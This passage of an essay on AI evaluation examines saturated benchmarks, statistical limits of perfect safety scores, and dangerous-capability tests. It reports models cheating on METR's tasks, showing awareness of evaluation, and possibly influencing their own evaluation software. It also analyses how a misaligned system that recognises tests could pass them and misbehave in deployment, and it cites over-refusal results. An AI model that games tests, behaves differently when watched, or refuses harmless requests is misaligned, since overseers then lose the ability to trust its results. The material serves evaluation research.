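METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. How the cheating attempts are treated also changes how Sol compares with other systems. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

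Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who needs the work done as specified. It makes less sense for an overseer trying to rule out a capability, because a system that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The 11.3-hour estimate could therefore be too low as a measure of capability. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as success.

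METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems, but it based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, and cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Systems that recognise the test

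An overseer who uses a test to predict how a system will behave in real use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. A system that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. Suppose an aligned system, one that shares the overseer's goals, passes every test, while a misaligned one passes every test it recognises and half of the others.

If the misaligned system never recognises a test, ten passes in a row favour alignment by 1,024 to 1. If it recognises each test with 90% probability, independently of the others, the ten passes favour alignment by only 1.7 to 1. If it always recognises tests, the passes are no evidence of alignment. The system may also recognise either every test or none, for example because all the items have the same unusual format. If there is a 90% chance that it recognises the whole benchmark, no number of passes can favour alignment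 by more than 1.1 to 1.

METR observed that Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what an overseer can do about such a system. In the paper's model, the system takes a good or a bad action in each test, and again if the overseer deploys it. Only the action in deployment has consequences. A good action in deployment gains the overseer G, and a bad one loses the overseer 1. A misaligned system gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the overseer doesn't deploy the system, both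 get 0. If the system knows when it is in a test, aligned and misaligned systems both behave well in tests, and the overseer learns nothing.

Now suppose the overseer can make tests look identical to deployment and erase the system's memory between them. A misaligned system must then take the good action with the same probability, p, every time. If the overseer deploys only after N good actions in N tests, the system's expected gain is

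pᴺ × (R − (R + 1)p)

which is highest when p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). Good behaviour makes deployment more likely, but any given action might be the one that counts, so the system sometimes takes the bad action and reveals itself.

| Number of tests | Misaligned system passes all, R = 1 | Misaligned system passes all, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 4.6% |
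| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

A system with more to gain from the bad action hides it for longer, but enough tests will expose almost any misaligned system.

Uncertainty about which action counts can also improve behaviour after deployment. With R = 9, a misaligned system would accept deployment even if it had to take the good action nearly 90% of the time. If G is 1, the overseer would gain about 0.8 on average from deploying it. To get this gain, the overseer runs many tests and commits to deploying any system whose share of good actions is above a threshold just under 90%. The arrangement fails without that commitment. An overseer who gains from deploying even misaligned systems would deploy them whatever the test results, so those systems would have no reason to behave well. The overseer can then do no better than deploying only aligned systems.

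An overseer who can't erase the system's memory could randomise the number of tests instead. Chen and colleagues prove that this works only if the overseer can commit to the plan in advance. Without commitment, a misaligned system that reaches the last point at which deployment could happen can distinguish deployment from a test, so it will take the bad action. An overseer who foresees this won't deploy the system on the basis of the tests.

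Overseers can still catch misaligned systems that get some clues about whether they are in a test, as long as every clue that appears in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. However, this may take a very large number of tests. If a system misbehaves only when it sees a clue typical of deployment, and that clue appears in one test in a thousand, the overseer needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance that the clue appears at least once. If the clue appears only in deployment, no number of tests is enough. A benchmark with a distinctive format is likely to have this weakness, because ordinary requests look different.

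The model also assumes that aligned systems never make mistakes, so a single bad action proves misalignment. An aligned system that fails 1% of tests by accident would pass 50 in a row only about 60% of the time, so the overseer would have to distinguish accidental failures from intentional ones. Chen and colleagues assume that the overseer can judge every test action correctly. They acknowledge that this is doubtful for long, economically valuable tasks, which may also be hard to simulate convincingly.

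## What a full score can and cannot show about safety

A system that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use. If it behaves the same in both, what a full score shows about safety depends on what the test measures. The overseer hopes for a full score on a test of safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, but a low score on a test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. A full score on a capability test means only that the overseer can't use the result to rule out that capability.

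### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a system refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If the trials are independent, a system with a failure rate of p gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials the limit is 0.99%, and a system that fails 1% of the time will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

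| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.0% | 70,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit for 41 trials is slightly lower than in the earlier intervals for a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, because those intervals split the 5% between both ends and only the upper end matters here.

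These limits describe the worst plausible case. An overseer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.33% after 300 straight passes, or about 3,300 failures in a million. A full score is not much stronger evidence of safety than a nearly full one, since one failure in 300 raises the limit only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the harm. For a system that occasionally gives a rude answer, 300 passes may be plenty. If a failure could kill someone and the overseer can tolerate only one in a million trials, the test needs three million trials without a failure, far more than people could grade by hand.

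### Why 99% and 99.9% look alike

Suppose one system behaves safely 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a test of 100 requests, they would get the following scores.

| Score out of 100 | Probability for the 99% system | Probability for the 99.9% system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 99 | 37% | 9% |
| 98 or lower | 26% | 0.5% |

If one system passes 99% of test items and another passes 99.9%, their scores on a 100-item test will be equal or one point apart about three times in four. Over a million uses, however, the first system would fail about 10,000 times and the second about 1,000. An overseer who considers the two rates equally likely at first would need to see a system pass 332 items in a row to favour 99.9% over 99% by 20 to 1.

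The same difficulty affects tests of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 50% and 80% time horizons but not 99% ones, because a 99% figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change it substantially.

With enough requests, a test of safe behaviour can separate systems even near the ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for requests that violate its usage policy. (A system card is Anthropic's version of a model card.)

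| Model | Harmless responses | Harmful responses in a million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 3,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 13,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 20,500 |

All four scores are within 2 points of each other, but Sonnet 4.5 fails more than six times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic considers these tests nearly saturated but still uses them to check that a new model is not clearly worse than its predecessors.

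### What the limit assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but variations on one request are not. Suppose the 300 requests are ten versions each of 30 basic requests, and that a system that fails on one version fails on all ten. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Repeating the same item has a similar weakness, because rerunning a task that a system always passes gives no information about the tasks it always fails. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

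The error margins in the system card are probably too narrow. Anthropic gives Opus 4.6's score of 99.64% a margin of 0.05 points. Even if that is only one standard error, a margin that small would require about 14,000 independent responses. But the test has about 6,000 handwritten requests, which Anthropic ran in seven languages and two modes. A request that gets a harmful answer in Arabic is probably more likely than most to get one in Hindi, so responses to the same request are probably not independent.

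The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble real requests. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use, 300 passes put no limit on the failure rate for that kind, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 3%.

Anthropic's tests for over-refusal show that a nearly full score on one test may not carry over to a harder one. These tests measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.09% of requests on the standard test, the fewest of the four models. Anthropic then generated a harder set, in which elaborate justifications or academic framing surround each harmless question. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of those, the most of the four, because it tended to treat the extra detail as a sign of deception. It refused just 0.04% of the English requests on the standard test, so the harder set being only in English does not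 explain the increase. Opus 4.6 refused less on the harder set, 0.04% compared with 0.68% on the standard test.

Requests from people who want harmful help also aren't a random sample, because these people can reword a request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is about 10%. Anyone who finds a wording that works can share it, and failures in use are then no longer independent.

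A full score limits only the rate of failures that the grader notices. If the grader overlooks half of the unsafe answers, 300 apparent passes are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, and acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle influence its own results this way. Anthropic does not think the risk was significant for this model, partly because it found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

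Developers also correct the faults their tests reveal. Anthropic noticed early in training that Opus 4.6 refused too many harmless requests with images, and fixed the problem. That is a sensible use of the test, but the final score may overstate how well the system handles requests outside the test.

### A full score on a test of dangerous capability

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities are what it calls rule-out evaluations. If a system scores below a set threshold on one, Anthropic concludes that the system lacks the capability. A system that scores above the threshold may or may not have the capability. To show that a system does have it, Anthropic uses harder tests, which it calls rule-in evaluations.

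The likelihood ratio explains this asymmetry. Suppose 98% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones would pass a test. A failure divides the odds that a system is dangerous by 45, and a pass multiplies them by 9.8. If systems improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so an overseer who thought there was a 10% chance of danger should raise it to 11%. A failure would still be strong evidence of safety, but few systems would fail.

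A full score doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. But it can't rule out danger either, because that requires an upper bound on capability and a full score gives only a lower bound.

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, is a lower bound of this kind. METR estimates a system's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs for each task, then finding where the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs enough tasks close in length to a system's horizon to locate it. Without them, the results could look much the same whether the true horizon is 20 hours or 100.

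The lower bound applies only to tasks like METR's. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR points out that real work is usually messier and that AI agents do worse on messy tasks. Leaks or undetected cheating would make the bound too high.

A low score can also mislead if the evaluator did not get the system's best performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, a system must speed up low-level code. Opus 4.6 made the code up to 190 times faster with the standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 8 hours to reach a speedup of 200 and about 40 hours to reach 300. Changing the harness alone moved the result from less than a working day of expert work to more than a working week.

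### How Anthropic decides when its tests are full

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy required it to judge whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said its automated biology tests for this threshold were "largely saturated" and no longer provided a meaningful signal for ruling out that the model had crossed it. Its cyber tests were also saturated, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress.

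A test can be full in this sense long before scores approach 100%. Anthropic counts CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, as saturated at 66%. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test that Anthropic uses for a lower threshold. Expert virologists average 22%, so the test had already stopped being useful for a rule-out. Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, either score would count as saturation only if it were close to the best achievable.

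A score near 100% also doesn't always mean that a system succeeds reliably. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on each challenge would solve about 96% of them by that rule. The rule is still a reasonable way to measure a threat, since an attacker can often keep trying.

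Saturated benchmarks can hide large differences between models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to selected partners in April was much better at developing exploits than those comparisons suggested. Saturation was only part of the confusion, because some people had also tested an earlier version that was close to GPT-5.5.

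Once the model had saturated its automated biology tests, Anthropic relied on red-teaming, in which experts probed the model for dangerous abilities, and on trials in which people worked with the model's help. In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for making a virus. Graders counted critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

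| Model that helped the participants | Average critical failures | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 days |

In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of growing capability. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 in the Opus 4.6 card. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, which met neither threshold, but it did affect the result two months later for Mythos Preview, which met only the old one.

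The stricter figure is defensible, since a protocol with four critical failures would not work. But an outside overseer learns little from hearing that the latest system has not crossed a threshold if the developer can move that threshold as its systems approach it. The averages are more informative, although the groups were small (10 people for Opus 4.6 and 12 for Mythos Preview) and the time limits varied.

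Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level AI researcher were also mostly saturated, so its decision depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. At first, 11 said such a replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 said it was likely and 2 said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five, some of whom had given answers that seemed inconsistent. It concluded that all five had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

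Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other 11, so the procedure could only lower the number of people who thought the model was capable. Even if the 0 is right and the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of staff could disagree under the zero-failure formula. Anthropic called this rule-out more tenuous than for any earlier model and prepared a report on sabotage risks as a precaution. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, agreed with the decision to release the model, but its author thought the process behind the decision was breaking down.

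For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic put less emphasis on the terms "rule-out" and "rule-in", partly because a new version of its policy no longer required a safety level for each model. The company wrote that the model saturated many of its "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". This left noisy evidence, such as trends in performance, and subjective evidence, such as reports from staff.

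The main question about weapons was now whether the model could help experts create novel ones, a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. If a third of the experts had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that the model might have crossed the threshold. On an automated test of designing genetic sequences, the model's average performance was in the top quarter of 57 human specialists but below the best of them, so this test could still measure some improvement.

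Anthropic made its next decisions partly by comparison. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. Comparison saves effort when the new model is clearly weaker than one that experts have already examined. It can't settle decisions about a new leading model, and it needs tests that can tell the two models apart.

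In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported cyber tests that can still distinguish between its models, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of these tests.

Human judgement was still decisive for biology and chemistry. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that the finding depends on subjective ratings that may come from fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in the genetic sequence test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. The review found no sign that any third party had checked the conclusion, and no new automated CB-2 test since May. Anthropic had described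 a very similar sequence test in April, so the gap may be longer than the review suggests.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Experts who rate a plan are still predicting whether someone could carry it out. Anthropic notes that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a significant gap between having the instructions and carrying them out in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) directly measured how novices performed in the laboratory.

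In a study between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know each participant's group.

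Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. One more success in the language model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

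The trial was much less informative than planned. Its organisers had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A test that nearly everyone fails has the same problem as one that nearly everyone passes, because few results can differ between the groups.

The easiest of the three core tasks, growing cells in culture, left more room for a difference to appear. The success rate was 69% with language models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a larger and statistically significant difference. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the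 models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

These results are far more modest than one would expect from the models' benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and leading models outperform experts on some of these. But experts write the benchmark questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

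The trial leaves open whether newer systems would help. Most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them are improving. A new trial with the same tasks and a similar success rate in the internet-only group would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

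## How evaluators can recover information from a full benchmark

When a benchmark saturates, developers usually replace it with a harder one. Evaluators can sometimes learn more from the old tasks by scoring them differently. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query and compares the result with a threshold, but the leaderboard records only a pass or a fail, so a query that just meets the threshold gets the same credit as one that runs ten times faster.

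### Graded scoring

Dong and colleagues studied this loss on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 contests in which competitors write programs to find the best solution they can to an optimisation problem. Its official score, which can keep rising above human level, separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. When they re-scored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant's result as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass-or-fail score ignored by how much. The three tiers returned when they gave credit for those margins, but not when they gave partial credit to runs below the median human.

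The researchers also tried higher pass marks. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the top ten, earlier models | Tiers in the top ten, later models | Earlier models with no credit in any contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's result | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's result | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at the level that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
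| Partial credit up to the median human, none above | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded credit above and below the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A single pass mark separates systems only near one level of ability, so raising it helps distinguish the newest systems but no longer distinguishes the older ones. Graded credit distinguishes systems in both groups. With only 40 contests, the third tier it produces is uncertain. But when Dong and colleagues resampled the contests, graded scoring produced at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while pass-or-fail scoring at the median human always put every system in the same tier.

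Their score needs two fixed points for each task: a baseline result that earns 0 and a reference result, such as an expert's, that earns 1. For a quantity such as speed, where more is better,

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. An invalid result scores 0. If the reference solution doubles a program's speed, a system that makes it four times faster scores 2 and one that makes it eight times faster scores 3. A system that makes it 16 times faster also scores 3, because of the maximum.

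With the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount to a task's score. On a linear scale, the eightfold speedup would score 7 and a hundredfold one 99, so a single task could outweigh all the others. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks account for 79% of the linear score but 11% of the logarithmic one. The maximum of 3 limits how much a weak reference can inflate a score. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, one expert improved a program's speed by 0.1%. Without the maximum, a system that doubled that program's speed would score almost 700.

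Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measurement behind each pass-or-fail result, such as speedup or error. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass or fail. But on a portfolio optimisation task that all three always passed, Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, while the other two models' was 1.3 times. On a task about recovering a damaged model, the largest median error was more than 35 times the smallest. The measurements also made two cheating runs by a fourth model stand out. The re-run took 156 runs and cost about $115.

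These differences are more useful for describing single tasks than for ranking the systems. Across all 13 tasks, graded scoring separated only one of the three tied pairs, Opus 5 and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when the researchers compared only passing runs. With three runs per task, the test was too small to reveal much about the overall order.

Graded scoring helps mainly when the pass mark has become too easy. On MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, scoring agents by whether they win a medal still separates them into four tiers, while the graded score separates them into three. Graded scoring can also lose information when results are combined poorly. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but failures dominate its average across tasks, and it puts all seven models in one tier, while pass-or-fail scoring of the same runs separates them into four.

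Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found a gradable quantity in only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, a customer service test. A bug fix, for example, is usually either right or wrong, so evaluators need other test items to tell systems apart.

### Harder and fresh items

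Hard items are expensive, and the host of Epoch AI's podcast said that benchmarks can now cost millions of dollars. They also take time to build, and AI systems improve in the meantime. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, described this happening with MirrorCode, a benchmark he developed with METR. An agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Adamczewski expected the tasks to be very hard, but by the time of the podcast, systems had already saturated many of the early ones.

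Evaluators can keep using MirrorCode as agents improve because they can make it harder by choosing longer programs. The same set-up works for a ten-line utility and for a program with millions of lines. When Adamczewski spoke, the largest program that an agent had definitely reproduced had about 16,000 lines. Agents had made progress on programs of around 100,000 lines but hadn't finished them. He suspected that a larger budget might be enough, so agents may soon complete these too.

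Greg Burnham recommended giving a current system a few tasks by hand before building anything, and releasing a small trial batch before the full benchmark. These steps would have exposed some of MirrorCode's easy tasks early. A benchmark can last a long time, however. GPQA dates from the end of 2023 and, by Burnham's account, took about two years to saturate. He credits this partly to the experts who reviewed each question.

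Fresh items also reduce the risk of leaks, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If one system scores 90% on the old version and another scores 80% on the new one, the new version may simply be harder. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions to the same system, called an anchor. Suppose the anchor scores 90% on the old version and 60% on the new one. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so they are 6 times as high on the old version. The system that scored 80% on the new version, with odds of 4 to 1, should then have odds of 24 to 1 on the old one, a score of 96%.

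This calculation assumes that both versions spread systems out equally. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked that assumption using the time horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its tasks. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If horizons doubled every six months on the old version, they would double every five months on the new one, and an analyst who joined the two series could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

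The evidence for that stretch is weak, since the 95% interval runs from almost no stretch to one that turns a doubling into a factor of 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch reliably would take about 31 systems that took both tests. The apparent stretch also depends on the scale. For six systems that took both MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro, the change looks like a uniform shift in log-odds, but the newer test appears to spread systems out more in raw percentages.

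Dong and colleagues needed fewer anchors. They split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half and linked the halves by re-running three agents, which was almost as accurate as re-running every old model. It helped that they had fixed baseline and reference results on every task. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, anchors are easiest to arrange when evaluators can run every system on every item, whereas human examinees rarely sit every version of an exam. But a link between two versions applies only to the kind of thing they tested. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) warns that linked agent scores are still not evidence about the models alone.

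### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same idea can link many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model took every benchmark, but enough took several to connect them all. The researchers fitted one equation to every score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

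The equation gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It has the same form as the item response model in which each item has its own discrimination, except that benchmarks replace items and the slope replaces the discrimination. A model that does well on benchmarks where other models do poorly gets a high estimated capability, even if it was never tested on the same benchmarks as the models it is compared with.

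Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index. Its *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. It also compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. Expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range.

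Near the ceiling, a small change in score has a large effect on the estimate. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.3. Epoch AI calculates that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the second rise represents almost three months of progress. A single error in the answer key could produce or hide a rise of that size.

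*A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, makes a similar calculation for FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% gives an index of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. These margins assume the same noise at every score, which the post describes as a poor assumption near the ends. If the noise shrinks near 100%, as Epoch AI's method assumes, the margin at 95% is about 1.7, still more than twice the margin at 50%. This margin also doesn't account for the chance that a single benchmark is unrepresentative. For example, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but its overall index is 166, partly because it is better at mathematics than at other tasks.

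Combining benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only if the models still get middling scores on some of them. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol has an index of 161.1 with an interval from 158.7 to 164.4, and Claude Opus 5 has 161.6 with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. GPT-5.1's interval is less than half as wide, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of the ceiling, because the scale is fixed at GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is very close to it.

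*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks used. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the 95% interval starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", which is true only while harder benchmarks keep appearing. If a leading system scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, the index could not include it, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates it for the newest ones, on which few models have done well.

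A single number also hides differences between systems. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Wrong answer keys cause another error, because the basic equation assumes that scores can reach 100%. If wrong keys limit a flawless system to 96% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the equation places it only 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is.

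### Reading transcripts

A benchmark score doesn't show how the system got its answers. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also study the log, which records an agent's instructions, actions and grading. They want to use it to check the assumptions that the score reflects capability, that the capability will carry over to real use, and that the agent works safely.

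Kirgis and colleagues' main evidence is a case study of τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle simulated customers under an airline's written policy. Each of 13 models attempted each of 50 tasks five times. On average, the models passed 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts. The team then judged 25 tasks to be faulty. Nine had expected answers that broke the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On the other 25 tasks, the models passed an average of 40.0% on all five attempts.

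Removing tasks that nobody passes raises any score, and the average score on the removed tasks was only about 1.6%. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they could have removed some that were merely hard. Amazon flagged 24 tasks in a separate review, and 20 of them were among those Kirgis and colleagues removed, which gives their judgement some support. If evaluators removed only those 20, the average would be roughly 34%, still well above the original.

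The logs also distinguished Gemini 2.5 Flash from GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar overall scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline that expects persistent customers should care more about this difference than about the overall score. An evaluator would want more than 13 such tasks before relying on the exact ratio.

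Other evaluators have found errors that made scores too high or too low. Some web agents reached correct answers by finding the benchmark's dataset online. On a test of reproducing scientific results, overly strict grading lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. In a METR study, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed, often because of poor code quality.

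Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that designers should build better benchmarks, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task. They also argue that the route to a success matters as well as the outcome, because a test is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere. An agent that copies an answer from a public dataset, for example, will not find one to copy when a customer brings a new problem.

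Objections about cost and reliability are harder to answer. People can't read millions of words of logs, so they use language models as judges, but these also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log for one specified behaviour is easier than doing the task, and that it yields more than spending the same money on extra runs, but they give no cost comparison. Their results suggest using the judges to narrow the search and having people make the final decision. GPT-5 flagged 35 airline tasks as faulty, and the human reviewers agreed about 23 of them. It missed only two that the reviewers considered faulty.

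An evaluator should read passes as well as failures. Reading failures reveals unfair tasks, but copied answers and other shortcuts mostly occur in passes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding which behaviour to look for before starting, checking that the log is complete, testing the judge against human labels on fresh examples, and then comparing how often the behaviour occurs in passes and failures.

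### Remaining failures, repeated runs and cost

A system that scores near the ceiling has so few failures that people can read them all. Vendrow and colleagues found that some of these failures are faults in the test and others are real mistakes. The real mistakes also differ in importance. A coding agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes a branch of the project both fail the task, but a buyer would much rather have the first. Evaluators can sort failures by their consequences to distinguish systems with equal scores.

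Repeated runs show whether failures are predictable. Suppose one system always fails the same 5% of tasks, and another has a 5% chance of failing any task on each attempt. Both average 95%, but the first passes 95% of tasks on all five of five attempts, while the second does so on only about 77%. A buyer could send the tasks the first system fails to a person, whereas the second system could fail any task.

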